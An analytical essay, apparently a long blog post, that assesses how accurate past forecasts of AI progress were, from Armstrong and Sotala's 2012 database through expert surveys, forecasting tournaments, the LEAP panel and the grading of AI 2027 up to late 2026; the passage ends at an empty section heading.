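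### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to collect past AI forecasts. It used 257 predictions that two other researchers had found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, most of them made before the funding slump of the 1980s and 1990s. It was too early to score the predictions with later dates.

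Gaps of fifty years between one expert's date and another's were common, so many of the experts had to be badly wrong whatever happened. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they couldn't tell experts from non-experts. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the failed predictions had shown the same habit. A date about twenty years off is convenient, because it makes the work seem important but probably won't arrive until the predictor has retired. (They found less support for a ruder theory, that researchers predict AI just in time to save themselves from dying. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.)

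The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how people justified their dates, which marked predictions that relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

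Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but the predictions of AGI researchers look more like those of futurists than those of other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group is more accurate, and the differences may come partly from selection. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years, but the database seems to count his whole survey as one prediction. A base rate taken from published predictions therefore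 probably exaggerates how often AI researchers as a group have wrongly predicted that human-level AI was near.

### The 2016 survey

A survey reduces this problem because the researcher decides whom to ask. In 2016 Grace, who founded AI Impacts, wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. She asked how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, beating professional poker players and writing a bestseller.

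In a quickly written post in February 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities checked the experts' answers. It judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, while the experts' median answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to come 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

The essayist Scott Alexander graded the same survey in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was even more impressed, calling the experts' accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, they placed six milestones too early and six too late.

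The experts' score of 0.21 is close to the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the true frequency in hindsight. The experts therefore owed most of their score to getting the overall pace right, and were less good at telling which tasks AI would master first. The following breakdown is based on the published forecasts and verdicts.

| Chance entered in the scoring | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
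|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The experts' forecasts were also somewhat better calibrated than the table suggests, because the scoring rounded their probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, and the scoring date fell in between, their forecast was counted as 10%. They also had some idea which tasks were easier. Shuffling their probabilities among the tasks at random would give a worse average score, about 0.27.

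The experts got the total about right because they were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language, and forecasters can't count on such errors cancelling out again. AI had not mastered four of the tasks that the experts gave even odds: beating the best players at the video games Starcraft and Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Five of the six tasks that AI mastered sooner than expected involved language or code.

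Some verdicts were also debatable. Alexander judged that AI could write a good high-school history essay by 2023, when the experts had expected it, but Rethink Priorities found no convincing example and marked the task as not achieved. Rethink Priorities gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number of milestones reached.

#### How wording moved the dates

The survey also asked, in two versions, when AI would be able to do all human work. The median answer was 2061 for when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The difference between tasks and occupations hardly justifies a 77-year gap. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, since occupations are made up of tasks.

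Rewording a question changed the forecasts even when its meaning stayed the same. Respondents gave a median of 40 years from the survey when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, but they said 30% when asked for the chance that it would happen within 40 years. For a song good enough for the American top forty, the first wording gave a 50% chance within ten years and the second gave 27.5%. Rethink Priorities checked ten milestones and found that the second wording produced later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

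Most respondents probably had no settled opinion about the distant dates and made one up when Grace asked, which is a good reason to give little weight to the exact year in any survey of this kind. Later surveys had the same gap between tasks and occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

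#### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, asking mostly different researchers identically worded questions. Their forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count in 2023, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

The 2022 respondents expected AI to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had already done so in 2019. Some of them may have assumed that a question about a solved problem must mean something harder. That doesn't explain why they failed to anticipate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

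Alexander attributes this to people picking a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. Six years passed between the surveys, and the median milestone moved three years further into the future. Forecasters can move a date later without being inconsistent, but language models improved a great deal between 2016 and 2022, which should have brought the language milestones closer. The experts did react to some news, moving the date for matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, from 2051 to 2027.

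If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. Forecasters usually gave five to ten years for a moderately hard task, which happened to be about right in 2016 but was much too long in 2022.

### Steinhardt's contests

Benchmark results are less open to dispute. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, gives the results.

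| | Best score when forecast | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

The forecasters' ranges failed as badly as their central estimates. They thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH.

Extending a trend may not have helped. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that scores rose very slowly with model size and concluded that substantial progress would need new methods. Anyone who extended that relationship would have forecast a low score, probably lower than the superforecasters'. Expertise didn't help either. Steinhardt wrote that he expected slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less. The 50% score came from one model, Minerva, which Google announced at the very end of June. Google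 had trained it on scientific and mathematical texts, and it wrote out its reasoning step by step.

In mid-2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following summer and did much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, so progress was slightly slower than his median forecast. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Both results were encouragingly near the middle, but two are too few to establish that he was calibrated.

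Still, Steinhardt had examined his large error and corrected it within a year. The experts in Grace's 2022 survey apparently hadn't made a similar correction, although they answered at about the same time.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) compared these answers with Metaculus's combined forecasts and found no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress.

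As in the 2016 survey, errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but the error was small enough that chance could explain it.

Prieto gives good reasons to be cautious about the interpretation that AI gets better at tests faster than it changes anything else. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before people had much chance to use ChatGPT, so the results of the economic ones could hardly have reflected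 its effects.

The forecasts weren't very accurate in any category. Metaculus used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and zero is the score for treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. About 30% of the forecasts did worse than zero. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, with the true value usually below the 10th percentile of their forecast. (An earlier and smaller Metaculus series on AI, with a mix of top forecasters and AI safety specialists, had scored 1.77 and also showed no overall bias.)

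Metaculus users had even more trouble with the date of AGI. On the easier of two popular questions, their forecast started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. It then drifted back up by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and fell again in the spring of 2022, when Google published its PaLM model. Several users admitted that PaLM had only confirmed a trend they already knew about. Their underlying probabilities may have been steadier than their median date, but the rise and the second fall are hard to defend together.

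Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to avoid such swings by building a model. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person, then extended the trends in the cost of computing and in what people would pay for it. In 2020 this gave a median date of 2052 for AI that could transform the economy. Two years later she moved her own median to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her and partly because she had changed some of the model's inputs and lowered her threshold for calling AI transformative. Her forecast moved this much because the trends don't show how much computing power is enough, although Alexander had hoped that an explicit model would be less affected by the prevailing mood.

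### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The fullest test of forecasts from before ChatGPT is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages and were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

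By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
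| Gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. Although superforecasters are cited as the best forecasters in the world, the outcomes they thought least likely included one of the most famous AI results of 2025.

Both groups also badly underestimated spending. Planned Obsolescence reports that they expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in the spring of 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million to train. Readers of the post who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters. The discussion seems to have made the experts less accurate on this question,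 even though they were the better-informed group.

#### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Participants made the opposite mistake about clean technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

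The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, and were closer to the truth in AI but further from it in climate technology. The AI experts and climate experts were different people, because the tournament counted someone as an expert only in their own subject. The climate result makes the experts' lead on AI harder to interpret. The AI experts may have known something about language models that the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may simply be enthusiastic about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is advancing quickly. The AI questions alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the hydrogen forecasts give some support to the second.

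#### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Overall, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Their typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, or at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

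Yet the typical participant couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that repeated the latest value and one that extended the recent trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that kept moving slowly in the same direction. People who think hard about such questions and depart from the formula will usually be slightly less accurate.

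The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

These results support extending trends, at least over two or three years, more strongly than they support relying on base rates. The superforecasters usually expected little change, which gave them good scores on most questions but poor ones where something large happened. Averaging over 38 questions hides this because a question about an olympiad gold medal counts about as much as one about a slight change in a price.

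#### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views about the rest of the century. People who thought AI quite likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 were about as accurate on the 38 questions as people who thought it very unlikely. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust.

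This result doesn't show that the worried participants are wrong, or that short-run skill is irrelevant. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and participants' accuracy varied so little that a correlation with anything else would be hard to detect. A test limited to AI questions would be more relevant but would have very few questions.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI stood out on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Participants with very different fears for 2100 may expect much the same in 2025, which is another reason to doubt that short-run scores will show who is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people make more extreme forecasts when nobody will be able to embarrass them by checking the answer. That is possible, but the pattern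 could also arise because a small yearly risk adds up over 75 years, or because some people expect AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

The tournament's participants discussed these risks for four months, with money at stake, but hardly anyone changed their mind. At the end, the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

### Bias or one shared surprise

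The AI forecasts that missed between 2021 and 2025 were about closely related questions, so together they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than a list of them suggests. In 2021, superforecasters' predictions for MATH and MMLU scores were too low. In 2022, researchers predicted that nine milestones would arrive later than they did. Both groups in the tournament gave low probabilities to all four AI results.

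How strongly the tournament results favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the four AI questions were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If a single cause lay behind all four results, the chance of getting them together could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The factor would then be about 4.

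The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because large language models produced all three benchmark scores, and a change that improves them on one test usually improves them on others. Similarly, ChatGPT alone accounts for five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey. The olympiad medal should count at least partly as a second surprise, because it came later and depended on newer methods that train models to reason at length before answering.

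Bad luck can't be the whole explanation, though. By the time the tournament closed, participants could have read that the best score on MATH had jumped from 7% to 50% in a year. Steinhardt took the jump as a sign that his view of the field was wrong, and his next forecasts were good. The superforecasters as a group still gave less than a 10% chance to the scores that followed on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters can fairly blame an unforeseeable advance for missing the first jump, but their later misses are harder to excuse because that jump was already public.

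The forecasts made before 2024 support only a narrow conclusion, that from about 2021 people underestimated how fast language models would improve on tests. The evidence is perhaps two or three independent observations, all from a period when progress was unusually fast. It doesn't show a general tendency to underestimate AI. Experts in 2016 expected too much of robots and game-playing programs, Metaculus users expected too much growth in computing and publications, and the published dates for human-level AI that had come due by 2012 were all too early. Raising every AI forecast because of the language-model results would have made those for laundry-folding robots less accurate.

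The tournament's next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the correct answer nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it less than a tenth more than the experts did (99% against 91%).

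## AI forecasts made since 2024

People who expected rapid AI progress did well at forecasting the benchmark scores of 2025. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict five benchmark scores and several other measures a year ahead. It reached most of the 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, which helped review the results, reports that most respondents had some experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, a much earlier date than AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey.

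| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

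(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 is a level set by human experts.)

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts were off by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have been off by 30.

The respondents were furthest off on Cybench, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. Based on written reasons from a few dozen of them, Epoch AI suspects that some thought the tasks were hard and didn't extend the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies not to publicize high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny. The respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected companies to train their models with that benchmark in mind.

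The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and these errors offset each other in the overall median. OpenAI measured the 24% itself. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, never measured o3 above 18.7%.

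Respondents could also give 80% intervals, but fewer than two in five gave valid ones. Across five related benchmarks, an average of 81% of these intervals contained the result, which is excellent calibration, though on a small test. Only 58% of the intervals for AI company revenue contained the result.

### Revenue, danger ratings and public concern

The respondents were less accurate on questions about the world outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct starting figure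 would have given only $19.2 billion.

By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

OpenAI rates how dangerous its models are in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. These questions are a poor test of whether people foresaw the dangers themselves, because the ratings also depend on what OpenAI chooses to admit.

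Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is decades away.

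### A panel of experts, superforecasters and the public

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who followed AI closely. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to learn what other informed people expect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The institute surveys them every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

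In the first three surveys, the median expert expected faster progress than the public on most questions. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress where they differed. Economists gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists.

| Question | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
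| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was the furthest off. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to score 90% or more by 2030, and Todd reports that it did so in 2026. Some of the rise may be due to changes in the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the score rose from 41% to 94% in nine months, and corrections can't explain most of that unless the models had already been solving nearly all the faulty problems.

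#### Five problems out of fifteen

LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of difficult programming problems. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, solving five of 15 problems from the third quarter of 2025. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025. Eight out of 15 would be 53%, and the organisers keep changing the set, so Todd may be citing a different model or a later set. The experts' forecast for 2026 was too low on either figure.

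With only 15 problems, luck matters a lot. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more of them about one time in six, and the question counts the best result from any model. A reader of the institute's post added that before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Counted that way, AI models together went from three solved problems to five.

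#### The slower of two trends

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed forecasters on how long the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Todd says AI reached three hours in April. He is probably using the date Anthropic announced the preview.

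A time horizon of 1.5 hours in late April would grow to about 3.4 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, and to nearly 8 hours if it doubled every three and a half. The experts' median therefore almost exactly matched the slower trend, while Todd predicted 6 hours.

The panel's longer-term forecasts were below even the slower trend, which would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Most participants must have either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or picked a year that sounded reasonable, as Alexander suspected the researchers in the 2022 survey had done.

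The superforecasters made more aggressive forecasts than the experts on this question, and they had also changed their minds more. The institute asked both groups to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts.

#### A probability that was not a probability

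Murphy and colleagues also reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The 23% is actually an expected share of votes, because the Forecasting Research Institute had asked people to predict how the panel's members would vote in 2030 on which of three scenarios best matched events. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of her colleagues to vote for "rapid". The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

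#### Forecasting by machine

AI may also have caught up with superforecasters at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on the same kinds of question. In early 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028. That July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched that score. Good Judgment Inc., which sells superforecasters' services, replied in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in 2024. The company has a motive to object, but the objection is fair. To settle the dispute, people and AI systems would have to answer the same questions at the same time.

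### Todd's scorecard

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers some of the same questions. He chose which ones to discuss and graded his own answers. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a reason to notice fast progress. But he also criticizes his own forecasts. He reports that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, both far too low, and that his median revenue forecast of $225 billion may have been too optimistic.

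He says that three of his five formal forecasts for the panel fell within his intervals and that the other two predicted progress that was too slow. But he wrote this before the deadlines, which biases the count. A record score can only rise, so by October a forecast for December can already have proved too low but can't yet have proved too high. The panel's results have the same problem. This bias could make a few small underestimates look like a pattern, but it can't explain why AI passed the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030 in 2026.

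Todd blames some of his errors on counting benchmark gains in percentage points instead of doublings. But a score above 50% can't double, so the odds of success (the chance that the AI system solves a problem divided by the chance that it fails) are a better scale for the whole range. If scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor in each period.

| Change in score | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
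|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 2% to 40.7% (FrontierMath, about a year) | 39 | 34 |
| 40.7% to 94% (FrontierMath, about nine months) | 53 | 23 |

At the end of 2025, a forecaster could have extended the past year's progress on FrontierMath in two ways. Adding another 39 points would have given about 80% for the end of 2026. Multiplying the odds by 34 again would have given 96%, much closer to what happened. But one year of data, much of it a single jump, was a weak basis for extrapolation, and the same method would have failed on SWE-bench Verified, where scores stayed below the level that the forecasters expected.

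### Unsolved mathematics

In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians have solved only one since the institute announced them in 2000.

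OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that one of its models had solved a problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd warns that this could take several years. In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. A computer check can't show that a theorem is important, or that the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians meant.

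If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, it came 28 years before the researchers' median date. But a median date is a poor guide to the chance they gave a proof in the next two years. If a researcher assumed the same chance each year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd, who was much more bullish about AI in general, gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

The LEAP experts seem to have been more open to the idea than the AI Impacts respondents. In the summer of 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Assisting is much easier than solving, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two surveys is due to the wording.

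Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves some credit, but singling him out afterwards is another case of the forecaster's dilemma.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

Unlike most dramatic forecasts, *AI 2027* contains many checkable figures. Its publishers have graded it twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and the method of combining them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed 12 months after publication would happen after 16 months.

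The rise from 65% to 70–90% doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because the later grading left out some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and used a different method to grade the effect of AI on research.

Actual revenue was ahead of the scenario. The scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic had reached $65 billion a year by the end of July. It puts OpenAI at over $40 billion, so the two companies' total agrees with Todd's. The scenario also had Chinese companies about six months behind the American leaders, and the actual gap was about seven months.

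The largest miss was public attention, which the AI Futures Project measured with a poll whose results have hardly changed. The group wonders whether it chose the wrong poll, since AI seems more prominent than a year earlier. That is plausible, because many people may worry about AI without considering it the country's biggest problem. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the leading American company is secure against major criminal hackers. Neither seems to have happened.

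The AI Futures Project also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers. When it wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The project later lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025, and an author explained in a comment (AI Futures Project, 2026) that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh. Real progress from a lower starting point looks slow when graded against the original figures.

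The speed-up is still hard to measure. A METR study in early 2026 suggested that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast, but Lifland and colleagues suspect that the employees exaggerate.

A good grade up to August 2026 covers only the less controversial part of the scenario. The explosive growth that made *AI 2027* famous comes later, when AI systems take over AI research. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, disagree about when its starting point will arrive, which is a system so good at coding that an AI company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it. If development goes as fast as it technically can, Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, Halstead's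 is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030.

### What company leaders predicted

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, but their best-known predictions are hard to grade because the leaders rarely said what would count as success.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI clearly wasn't writing 90% of code across the software industry by that September. In October, Amodei said the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If he had meant only those companies, the forecast was far less dramatic than most listeners thought. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to AI's economic effect, because a programmer who has to specify, check and repair the code may save only a little time.

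Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. His forecast was wrong on any ordinary reading. By May 2026, AI was better than nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but the best system on METR's chart still failed one time in five at software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours.

Other leaders' dates haven't passed yet. Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of leading AI companies expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The panel's median expert, asked in 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median year given was 2050. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as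 much as a person. A company leader could therefore announce human-level AI in 2028 without proving most of the panel wrong.

When Amodei warned about entry-level jobs in May 2025, he also said unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts this with the LEAP experts, who expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. Unemployment has stayed far below 10%, but that is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast so far. If we spread his probability evenly over the four years from May 2026 to May 2030, only about a tenth of it falls before October 2026.

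### Output and employment

Most forecasters expected AI to have only small effects on output and employment by now, and they have been right. Murphy and colleagues found in November 2025 that AI's overall effects on employment were still small, and Todd saw no large effects on employment or GDP a year later. He had predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while".

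That forecast was easy, though, because employment and GDP rarely change much in two years. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have made it by assuming no change. Longer-range forecasts are also cautious. In early 2026, academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public all gave a median forecast of 2.5% for annual US growth by 2030, compared with about 2% in official and private forecasts. Even assuming that AI would surpass people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of only about 4%.

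There are two possible exceptions to the small economic effects seen so far. Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that roughly half of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom. Most of that contribution was spending on data centres and software, which adds to GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive. AI may also be reducing the hiring of early-career workers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with a year's experience or less made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters on the panel attributed the drop to AI, and others to the wider economy.

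### Capability and social effect

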